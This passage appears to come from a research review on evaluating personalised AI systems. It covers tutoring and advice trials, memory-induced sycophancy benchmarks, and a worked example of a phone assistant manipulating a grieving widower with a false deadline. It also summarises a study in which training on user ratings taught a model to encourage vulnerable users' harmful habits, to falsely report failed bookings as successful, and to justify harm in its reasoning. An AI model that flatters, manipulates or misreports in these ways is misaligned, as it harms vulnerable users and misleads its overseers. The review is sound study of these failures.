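*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest results, from a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All 770 students in the analysis had the same lessons and the same generic chatbot, and only the order of the practice problems was personalised. For half the students, the comparison group, problems went from easy to hard within each module. For the others, an algorithm estimated each student's starting level, likely ceiling and speed of learning from evidence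 such as the number of serious attempts at a problem and whether the student asked the chatbot for explanations or just for the answer. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and assigned the first problem from the most promising one.

At the end, students sat a written exam with no digital devices. The personalised group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, which would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations and experienced students gained almost nothing, but these estimates are imprecise and the difference between them could be due to chance.

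Both groups completed the same number of problems, but the personalised group spent more time on them and asked the chatbot better questions. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra engagement accounts for nearly all the gain, but they did not randomly assign engagement, so they cannot be sure. They also equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, based on average progress in general skills, which may be a poor guide to progress in an introductory programming course. Their result is good evidence for choosing suitable exercises, but they did not test whether a chatbot should tailor its explanations.

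Other tutoring trials tested different things. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) compared a tutoring model with human tutors among 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Pupils with the AI did at least as well, but expert tutors checked every AI message and revised it where necessary. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared Medly, a platform offering personalised science practice, with pupils' ordinary self-directed revision. That comparison can help a school decide whether to adopt Medly but cannot isolate the effect of personalisation.

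In *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (Qin and Yu, 2025), one comparison group took a self-paced online course with a chatbot, and another had a human teacher. Students with an AI agent that lectured and answered questions felt more in control than either group and finished sooner. Because the agent also delivered the lectures, the result mixes the effect of changing the teacher with any benefit from adapting to the student.

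For health and other personal advice, the closest comparison is a UK trial with 2,302 people. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had participants talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships. For half of those seeking advice, the model had their demographic details, questionnaire responses and answers about the problem. The other half used the same model without this information. A control group chatted about hobbies.

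Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of people with the personalised version said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those with the generic one. Their well-being was also slightly better, by 0.05 points on a combined score, but no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. Discussing a personal problem had lowered well-being at first, and the researchers think personalisation probably softened this effect without providing lasting improvement.

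The rise of four percentage points in advice-following is therefore hard to count as a benefit in itself. Participants were also about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice, which suggests that they were no more careful when a mistake would matter more. The danger was small in this trial because the researchers filtered out harmful replies, and only 0.09% of the model's messages needed filtering. The same increase would be more worrying in an assistant that often gave bad advice.

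A combined well-being score can also hide which aspects of well-being changed. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of the well-being app Flourish among students. The app supported positive feelings such as calm but had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger. Because the trial tested the app as a whole, it does not show whether the tailored features were responsible.

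Comparable public trials in customer service are hard to find. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which personalised product recommendations increased trust, but a customer can trust a recommendation and still buy the wrong product. A telephone company could run a more useful test by giving two groups of customers the same support chatbot, but letting it see contracts and past faults for only one group. The company could then compare how many customers in each group had to contact it again about the same problem within a fortnight. Satisfaction scores would be a secondary outcome, because a friendly chatbot can get a high score without solving the customer's problem.

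### A trial that a developer could run

To find out whether memory improves the chemistry tutor, a developer needs to assign students at random to three groups. One uses the tutor with memory, another uses it without memory, and the third revises as usual. The first two groups must have the same model and instructions, including those on tailoring, so that the only difference is whether the student's record contains anything. Comparing these two groups measures the effect of memory, and comparing them with the third shows whether the tutor is worth using.

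Before the trial starts, the developer should check that both versions' replies to the same questions are similar in length and warmth. It should also publish its choice of main outcome, which here is the exam.

| Outcome | Measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Written exam without the tutor | End of term and one month later |
| Reliance | 20 questions, each answered before and after seeing the tutor's answer, which is wrong six times | Weeks 1, 6 and 12 |
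| Stated trust | Student's estimate of the chance that each of the tutor's answers is right | Weeks 1, 6 and 12 |
| Liking | Rating of the tutor and wish to keep using it | Weeks 1, 6 and 12 |

To measure reliance, the developer should look only at questions on which the student and the tutor initially disagreed, and compare how often students switch to the tutor's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. Memory has helped if students switch to right answers more often without also switching to wrong ones more often. The tutor is right on 14 of the 20 questions (70%), so students who on average give it a 90% chance of being right trust it too much. Students should see the correct answers as soon as each test ends.

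A 12-week school term is long enough for the memory to fill and the novelty to fade. Many studies are shorter. Chung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 31 of 44 studies of learning with ChatGPT lasted eight weeks or less.

The number of students depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a 90% chance of finding a true difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

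n = 21 / d².

This gives 234 people per group for a difference of 0.30. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 per group to correct for testing several outcomes, but dropouts and exclusions left them with about 330. A developer who wants to finish with 380 students per group, and expects to lose a tenth of those recruited, should recruit about 420 per group, or 1,260 in all.

Even that may be too few for a tutor. Detecting an effect of 0.15, like the one in Taipei, requires about 930 students per group. The developer can reduce the number by recording students' earlier chemistry grades and adjusting for them in the analysis. If those grades explain half the variation in exam scores, about 470 per group will be enough.

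## Testing for misplaced personal details and undue agreement

An assistant can misuse a correct fact about a user. It may mention the fact in an unrelated answer, which is irrelevant personalisation, or it may let the user's opinions soften a correction, which is sycophancy. Suppose an assistant has a note that a woman loves cooking and believes that rinsing raw chicken makes it safer. If she asks why some web addresses begin with "https" and the assistant compares encryption to a covered casserole, the reference is only annoying. If she asks how to prepare a chicken and the assistant tells her to rinse it first, it has endorsed a habit that spreads bacteria around her kitchen.

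### Personal details in the wrong place

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test questions for 20 users with long conversation histories. The histories come from an existing collection of two-person dialogues, with one speaker treated as the user and the other as the assistant. A language model summarised each user's interests and drafted the questions, and two human reviewers had to approve each one.

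In 318 questions, the subject is entirely outside the user's interests, as when a keen cook asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Another 100 are "baiting" questions, which touch on something in the user's history but aren't about the user. The cook might ask why sugar turns brown when heated, for her daughter's chemistry test. A further 882 test repetition, which is when the assistant keeps returning to the same personal material as the user asks different questions about related subjects. The remaining 400 test sycophancy, using false statements, one-sided moral claims and questions about past events that never happened.

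A language model scores the replies on irrelevance and sycophancy. For repetition, the researchers compute the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a user's replies and subtract it from 1. Higher is better for every score. The results for GPT-4o-mini below are out of 100, and the average weights irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy equally.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Baiting questions | Repetition | False facts | Average |
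|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 41.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 |

A model without memory cannot bring up stored personal details, so its near-perfect scores for avoiding irrelevant ones mean little. Among systems with memory, those that summarise users or link events did worse than simple retrieval, partly because they returned notes even when nothing in the record was close to the question. The models also gave notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. This may help explain why irrelevant details appeared in answers, but attention weights are only a rough guide to what changed an answer.

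The repetition score is the least convincing of the measures. A runner who asks five questions about training for a race may need to hear about her bad knee in all five answers, and a good assistant would lose marks for repeating it.

To build *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that make models fail. One model wrote a few memories and a question, three others answered, and a judge rated how badly the memories distorted the answers. The software then generated variations on the worst cases and repeated the process. Cases that also caused failures in three models not used in the search went to human reviewers, who checked that they were realistic. The finished benchmark has 200 cases of irrelevant memories, 200 of sycophancy and 100 in which a good answer needs the memories.

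Each of 18 models answered the irrelevance and sycophancy cases three times. The judge scored every reply from 1 to 5, and a case counted as a failure if any of the three replies scored 3 or more. On the irrelevance cases, the median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. Memories of school and other formative experiences intruded most often on questions about health.

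A failure rate of 53% does not mean that half of all replies misused a memory. If each reply failed independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in three would be

1 − (1 − p)³,

which reaches 53% when p is only 22%. Replies to the same case are unlikely to be independent, so the true rate per reply could be anywhere between 18% and 53%. Either figure would overstate the problem in everyday use, since the researchers chose the cases for their difficulty. But the failures did depend on the memories. When the researchers swapped memories between cases at random, failure rates fell by a factor of between 2 and 12.

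The median failure rate on the sycophancy cases was 97.8%, and even GPT-5.2 failed 59% of them. Because most models failed almost every case, the test can show that a weakness exists but is of little use for ranking models.

The 100 cases that need memory help identify models that avoid irrelevant memories but also neglect relevant ones. GPT-4o brought up irrelevant memories in only 13% of the irrelevance cases, but it failed to make full use of relevant ones in 53% of the cases that needed memory. Claude Opus 4.5 would rank below GPT-4o on the irrelevance cases alone, where it failed 18%, but it failed only 2% of the cases that needed memory.

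### Judging whether a claim deserved agreement

A test that only counts agreement penalises an assistant for agreeing with users who are right and for showing sympathy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found that Reddit users dealing with trauma or isolation often looked for affirming replies. An assistant can acknowledge that a user feels betrayed by their sister without confirming that she planned to betray them.

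Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore measure agreement only against what the claim deserved. Their test set, SycoDrift, which they built at Meta, contains 3,298 messages written for 953 invented people. The grading has three steps:

1. Before any model replies, an annotation records how well supported the user's claim is. The full scheme has seven labels: valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable.
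2. A language model classifies the reply on a scale from a strong challenge, through clarifying questions, neutrality and omission, to explicit endorsement.
3. The grader combines the two and flags the reply if it fails to challenge a claim that called for correction.

If the cook writes that she rinses chicken for safety and the reply only recommends a large bowl, the grader would flag the missing correction as an omission. But if she says she prays before meals, the assistant has nothing to correct. The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 replies and the consensus of five experts on 93% of another 99.

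The researchers then gave 14 models the same messages preceded by different text, and compared the rates of undue agreement with the rate for the messages alone.

| Text before the user's message | Change in undue agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of that user | +6.97 pp |
| Profile of somebody else | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding questions | −1.45 pp |
| 32,000 tokens that include personal conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 pp |
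| The user's profile, then 32,000 tokens of technical questions | +2.42 pp |
| The user's profile, then 32,000 tokens of the user's own conversation | +3.53 pp |

Another person's profile had little effect on undue agreement, so the increase does not come simply from adding a paragraph about someone. Length does not explain it either, since the long technical text slightly reduced undue agreement. Personal conversation had a small effect of its own, even when it came from a different user. That part of the increase is not a response to the individual, and may come from the conversation's sociable tone.

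The profile had the largest effect when it came immediately before the message. With 32,000 tokens of technical questions in between, it added 3.87 points to the rate seen with those questions alone, compared with 6.97 points when nothing came in between. A developer who tests a profile only at the start of a conversation will therefore measure its effect when it is strongest.

The matching profile made all 14 models more agreeable, but the increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without any profile, the models' rates of undue agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The profile added about as much when the claim was highly consequential (7.0 points) as when it was less so (6.9 points). Without a profile, undue agreement averaged 34% when users signalled that they did not want to be contradicted and 14% when they seemed open to it.

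### Two weeks of real conversation

SycoDrift uses invented users, whose one-paragraph profiles are tidier than most people's records. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversation histories from 38 American college students. The students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks to ask whatever they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each.

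The researchers then measured two kinds of sycophancy. "Agreement sycophancy" is excessive approval of the user. To test for it, they chose ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They rewrote these as dilemmas that any student might have. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

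| Model | No context | Unrelated dialogues | User's history | User's memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 pp | +12 pp | +45 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | | +2 pp | +33 pp |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 pp | +4 pp | +16 pp |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 pp | +25 pp | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, the memory profile had a much larger effect than the history it summarised. One possible reason is that a summary puts the user's traits and opinions in a few prominent lines. Another is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise, which the raw history lacked.

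The unrelated dialogues contained nothing about the user, but they still made some models more agreeable. This result is less reliable for Llama because the model produced gibberish with 55% of those dialogues, which the researchers excluded.

"Perspective sycophancy" is excessive reflection of the user's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each proposed government policies on subjects such as abortion, trade and taxes, with and without a student's history. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how close each answer was to their own politics. History alone made no significant difference. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its answers a quarter to half a point closer than when it could infer nothing. This shift is excessive if the student asked for an explanation of tax policy, but not if she wanted arguments for her side in a debate.

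In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that personalisation made replies more emotionally accommodating across nine models, but its effect on the models' independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing. Testers should therefore score warmth and agreement separately.

### When a remembered belief replaces the evidence

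*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use memories appropriately. In three of its five tasks, a memory should not decide the answer. The model should not name a city as the capital because the user is fond of it, omit required details from a team report because the user likes concise writing, or rank the user's favourite laptop above one with better specifications. The other two tasks require the model to follow a user's updated preference instead of the old one, and to use a current preference to give better advice.

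All seven memory systems made both tested models less accurate on factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% correctly without memory and 56–63% with it. The share of its answers that followed the user's mistaken belief rose from 19% to 32–43%. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49% correct to 26–36%.

Better search would not solve most of this. For three of the memory systems, 61% to 62% of errors occurred after the system had found the information it needed. When one of them, A-Mem, was run with Qwen3-8B, it retrieved both the old and the new preference in 99% of the update cases, but the model chose correctly in only 24% of those.

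Memory systems can also keep a user's mistake while discarding the correction. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morals. They then asked the model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or the notes a memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

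With notes from Mem0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this on 40.2% of the moral questions, compared with 1.6% when it had the whole conversation. On the science and medical questions the rates were 10.2% and 6.1%. Mem0 and MemOS draw their notes mainly from what the user says, so the notes may omit an objection from the assistant. When the simulated user accepted the correction, GPT-5.2's rate on the moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

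Memory could also correct a model's mistakes. When GPT-5.2 had been wrong and the simulated user's belief was correct, stored notes led the model to the right answer in 38% to 43% of science cases and at least 72% of moral ones. The notes moved its answers towards the user's view whether or not that view was right.

### Why the reported effects differ so much

Some of the published figures are absolute and others are relative. Hu and colleagues report that memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1% of the score without memory. GPT-4o-mini with MemU, for example, lost 43 points, or 51% of its score. Jain and colleagues write "+45%" for a rise of 45 percentage points, from about 30% to 75%. Bensal and colleagues highlight a 25-fold increase from a starting rate of 1.6%. The next table puts several results on one scale.

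| Study and model | Comparison | Rate before | Rate after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, average of 14 models | No profile, then matching profile | About 22% | About 29% | +7 pp |
| Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No context, then memory profile | 30% | About 75% | +45 pp |
| Xiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, factual questions | No memory, then seven memory systems | 19% | 32% to 43% | +13 to +24 pp |
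| Bensal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, moral questions | Whole conversation, then Mem0 notes | 1.6% | 40.2% | +39 pp |
| Bensal and colleagues, GPT-5.2, science questions | Whole conversation, then Mem0 notes | 4.9% | 7.8% | +3 pp |

The remaining differences are large, and the type of question seems to matter more than whether the histories were real. Effects were larger on moral questions and personal dilemmas, where a model has more room to take the user's side, than on science questions with a fixed answer. Real histories do not explain the differences, because Jain and colleagues found both the biggest increase in the table and, for GPT-5.1, no significant change. The researchers also set different thresholds for failure. Jain and colleagues passed any reply that hinted at fault, whereas PersistBench failed a model for one bad reply in three.

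The judges differed too, but their errors probably don't account for the larger effects. If a judge misclassifies a share e of replies, with equal error rates in both directions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. The judge used by Jain and colleagues agreed with human annotators on 81.5% of replies, so it would show only 63% of a true difference. The SycoDrift grader, at about 92%, would show 84%. Errors of this kind would therefore have made the effects in the study of students look smaller. A judge could still exaggerate an effect if it tended to misclassify warm, personal replies as agreeable.

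Developers should not use these figures as estimates for their own products. The studies agree on the direction of the effect for most models, but its size depends on the model, the questions and how the software presents the memory.

### Ratings, grading rules and context

People's ratings are usually blamed for undue agreement, since users may reward a model for agreeing with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three public datasets in which people had chosen between replies. For each, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable reply from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people across five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement that was warranted by the claims.

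Worryingly, though, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when a user's claim about a moral or personal matter was invalid, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers did not train a model on these choices, so they could not say how much sycophancy a model would learn from them. PRISM-X does show that fine-tuning on ratings can increase sycophancy.

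Many developers have a language model grade replies during training against written criteria, and these criteria can have a similar effect. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write criteria for 20 appealing values, such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, small Llama models graded for these values agreed unduly in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models graded for the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects, so the experiment shows that well-meant criteria can teach a model to agree unduly, but not how often this happens.

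Context produced the largest change in the study, but the comparison with the other causes is uneven. The grading experiment used one small model and a short training run, whereas the context experiment used 14 finished products. Those products may already have learned to please people, and a profile may have this effect by giving such a model more to agree with.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several of these causes. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

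The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. The later experiments give more reason to suspect memory in general, but don't show how much it contributed to this episode.

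OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because the trial users liked it. It has since said it will treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### What flattering advice does to people

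*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, suggests that people don't discount flattery from AI models, which makes it a more serious fault. The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, including when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. In one case quoted by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o blamed the park and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

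In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues then found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and to repair it. Participants still trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more likely to want to use it again, as the team had already reported in a 2025 preprint.

The experiments measured intentions, so they do not show how many people failed to apologise to a real friend. They also did not depend on a stored profile, but they show why undue agreement matters whatever causes it, and why a developer who optimises for return visits may end up encouraging it.

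### A paired test on 100 questions

A developer can test whether its user profiles increase undue agreement by sending a model the same messages with and without them. For example, a tester could use 100 messages that each contain a checkable mistake, such as "I rinse chicken to make it safe. Which bowl should I use?" The tester would send each message in two fresh sessions with the same model and instructions, including the user's profile in only one. A judge who cannot see the profile would then mark whether each reply corrected the mistake.

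| | Corrected with profile | Not corrected with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected without profile | 71 | 12 |
| Not corrected without profile | 5 | 12 |

Without the profile, the assistant let 17 mistakes pass (5 + 12). With it, the assistant let 24 pass (12 + 12), an increase of 7 percentage points. Only the 17 questions on which the two replies differed tell the developer anything about the profile. If b is the number that got worse and c the number that got better, the standard error of the difference is

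√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(17 − 49/100) / 100 ≈ 4.1 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −1 to 15 points. The profile may have done no harm, or it may have nearly doubled the number of missed corrections. Using two separate sets of 100 questions would have given a larger standard error of 5.7 points.

One hundred questions are enough to detect an effect as large as the one Jain and colleagues found in Gemini, but not an effect of the average size in SycoDrift. For a 90% chance of detecting a 7-point increase with this much disagreement between paired replies, the developer would need about 360 questions. The developer could also repeat each question several times and average the results to reduce the influence of chance. It should not count a question as failed whenever any repetition fails, because the failure rate would then rise with the number of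 repetitions.

Three additions to the test would make the result easier to interpret. The developer could send the same messages with another user's profile to see whether the increase depends on the profile matching the user. The test could also include correct claims, to detect an assistant that has learned to contradict users even when they are right. Some questions should require the profile, such as a request for dinner ideas from someone with a nut allergy, to show whether a fix makes the assistant ignore relevant details.

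### Withholding, rewriting or ignoring the notes

The most direct fix is to withhold the profile when a question is factual. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a simple version that passed on only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's. Raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.6 reduced the average failure rate on irrelevant memories from 50% to zero, and on sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the system had in effect stopped using its memories. Having a second model choose the memories had smaller effects. Failures on irrelevant memories fell to 31%, and failures on questions that needed memory rose from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, presumably because a user's mistaken belief about chicken is relevant to a question about chicken.

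Sorting notes by what they describe would probably work better than sorting questions. "Which painkiller can I take?" is a factual question, but a safe answer depends on the user's blood pressure. The assistant needs facts about the user's circumstances, but not the user's theory about painkillers. A developer could label each note as a circumstance, a taste or a belief about the world when saving it, and withhold the beliefs unless the user asks about them. The paired test would show whether this works.

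Rewriting the notes is more promising than a strict cut-off. A neutral note would record that the user believes rinsing chicken is safer and that the assistant explained why it isn't. Bensal and colleagues tested two similar changes on GPT-5.2 with Mem0. One made the memory system extract notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's, and the other replaced the notes with a short prose summary of what both had said. They also tried a warning that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions.

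| What the model received | Undue agreement, moral questions | Undue agreement, science questions | Accuracy on a separate memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | 41.0% | 7.8% | 73.6% |
| Ordinary notes with a warning | 26.5% | 5.8% | 72.6% |
| Notes from both speakers | 20.3% | 5.6% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary | 12.8% | 4.7% | 75.7% |
| Whole conversation | 6.1% | 4.9% | |

The summary reduced undue agreement most and also improved recall. It was about as long as ordinary notes, so the gain did not come from giving the model more text. On moral questions, however, the summary still produced about twice as much undue agreement as giving the model the whole conversation. The researchers' summaries also had no way to update old information, which a product used for months would need. And a summary can preserve a correction only if the assistant made one.

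Telling the model to ignore its notes, or to treat them with caution, is easy but unreliable. In MemSyco-Bench, telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate raised its accuracy by 31.6 points on conflicts between memory and evidence when it had the full dialogue. The same instruction lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on questions where the model should have used memory. Asking "Are you sure?" after the answer was worse, reducing average accuracy by 10 to 28 points. Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with other fixes. Those that most reduced misuse of memory, by up to 20%, often made the assistant worse at recalling what users had told it.

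Specific instructions work better than general caution. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to revise a prompt repeatedly based on a model's failures. The final prompt told the model to separate directly relevant memories from irrelevant ones and never to treat a user's beliefs as fact. It balanced safety and useful recall better than a prompt written from the judges' criteria alone. For an assistant like the cook's, a developer could combine such an instruction with summaries that keep past corrections, then rerun the paired test, including the questions that need her profile.

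## Testing for manipulation and undue influence

Whether an assistant persuades or manipulates someone depends on the means it uses. Suppose a phone company's assistant is talking to a 71-year-old widower whose contract is about to end. Its notes record that he uses little data and rings his daughter in Canada every Sunday.

In one conversation, he asks which plan to take. The assistant tells him that the £10 plan covers his data but charges 25p a minute for calls to Canada, while the £25 plan includes them, so the £25 plan is cheaper if he makes more than an hour of these calls a month. It adds that the company earns more from the £25 plan. He asks what happens if his daughter rings him instead, and it answers that the £10 plan would then be enough.

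In another conversation, he asks the same question. The assistant replies that many people his age have been cut off from family when it mattered most, and that the £25 plan is available only until midnight. When he says he wants to think about it, the assistant asks whether his wife would have wanted him to take the risk. There is no deadline, and the company has instructed the assistant to sell the more expensive plan.

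Both conversations use the same facts about him and could end in the same purchase. The first is persuasion because he can check every reason, including the company's interest. The second is manipulation because it uses a false deadline and his grief, which would work whether or not the plan suited him. Mentioning his daughter is not manipulative in itself, since being able to afford to ring her is a good reason to choose a plan.

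*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots, ties manipulation to influence that disregards or works against people's interests. A definition based on the methods used is easier to test, because it is easier to check whether a claimed deadline is real than to determine what is good for someone. But the paper also traces some manipulation to the design stage, when developers set goals such as engagement or compliance, so testers need to know what the developers rewarded as well as what the system wrote.

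Tests need to answer two questions separately: whether a model can learn to manipulate particular users without being told to, and whether knowing about a user makes an AI more persuasive.

### Learning to target vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether manipulation can arise as a by-product of training on users' approval. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Starting from a small Llama model that already had safety training, they repeated this cycle:

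1. The model replied to simulated users, each of whom had a problem or a request.
2. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely.

The model learned harmful behaviour within a few cycles. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for them. The model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the stock so nobody would notice. The model also learned to say failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the error. When users were unsure whether to try risky activities, it left out the drawbacks. Larger models from Google's Gemma family learned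 similar behaviour.

All of these users rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for conversations resembling therapy, so the researchers reduced the share of such users, eventually to 2%. These vulnerable users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds suggested independence. The trained model encouraged the vulnerable users' harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

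To see why training favours this, suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

| The model's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 |

Targeting vulnerable users gains only 0.1 points, but no other strategy scores higher. If the model cannot tell who is vulnerable, encouragement has the higher expected score only when 9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p), where p is the probability that a user is vulnerable. This requires p to exceed about 55%.

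The model could make this guess without a label such as "gullible". In follow-up tests in which half of the users were vulnerable, it learned to guess from a user's favourite colour when that was the only difference between the profiles of vulnerable and other users. When both groups began with identical messages, the model had to rely on the rest of the conversation. It made more mistakes, but still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Deleting sensitive notes from a profile may therefore not prevent targeting.

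### Why an average failure rate hides it

The next table compares two invented models, each tested on 10,000 users. One fails at random, and the other targets the vulnerable 2%.

| Users | Harmed by the model that fails at random | Harmed by the model that targets |
|---|---|---|
| 200 vulnerable users | 4 (2%) | 180 (90%) |
| 9,800 other users | 196 (2%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| All 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |

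The models would look equally safe in a report that gave only the average. Testing a small random sample of users would not help much either. A sample of 100 would include two vulnerable people on average, and about 13% of such samples would include none (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

Standard benchmarks similarly often missed the problem, because their questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and often found no change even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of simulated users had rewarded them, the scores were no different from the original model's.

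### How far the remedies worked

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. But it made the models look safer on benchmarks, which could mislead a developer into releasing a harmful model.

They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions, including one with a stricter threshold and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking test, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This subtler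 behaviour was harder to detect with the filter.

Reading a model's reasoning was not a reliable check. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The simulation was artificial in some ways. For instance, bookings always failed, and users who took risky advice always enjoyed the result. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but does not estimate how often it happens in products.

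Later work has found milder effects with real feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model on the "Love" reactions that people gave to a chatbot's messages. When these reactions had the most weight, the model began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update also included a reward based on users' ratings. Neither case shows a model singling out vulnerable people, so the evidence for such targeting still comes from simulated users.

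A person's vulnerability to manipulation may also change with the situation. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's compliance with manipulative replies varied with the framing, and appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. Some effects remained a week later, and people who were repeatedly exposed to manipulative replies recovered less. Someone who usually resists a false deadline may give in to one after a bereavement, so testers should vary the situation as well as the type of user.

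### Advertising inside the answer

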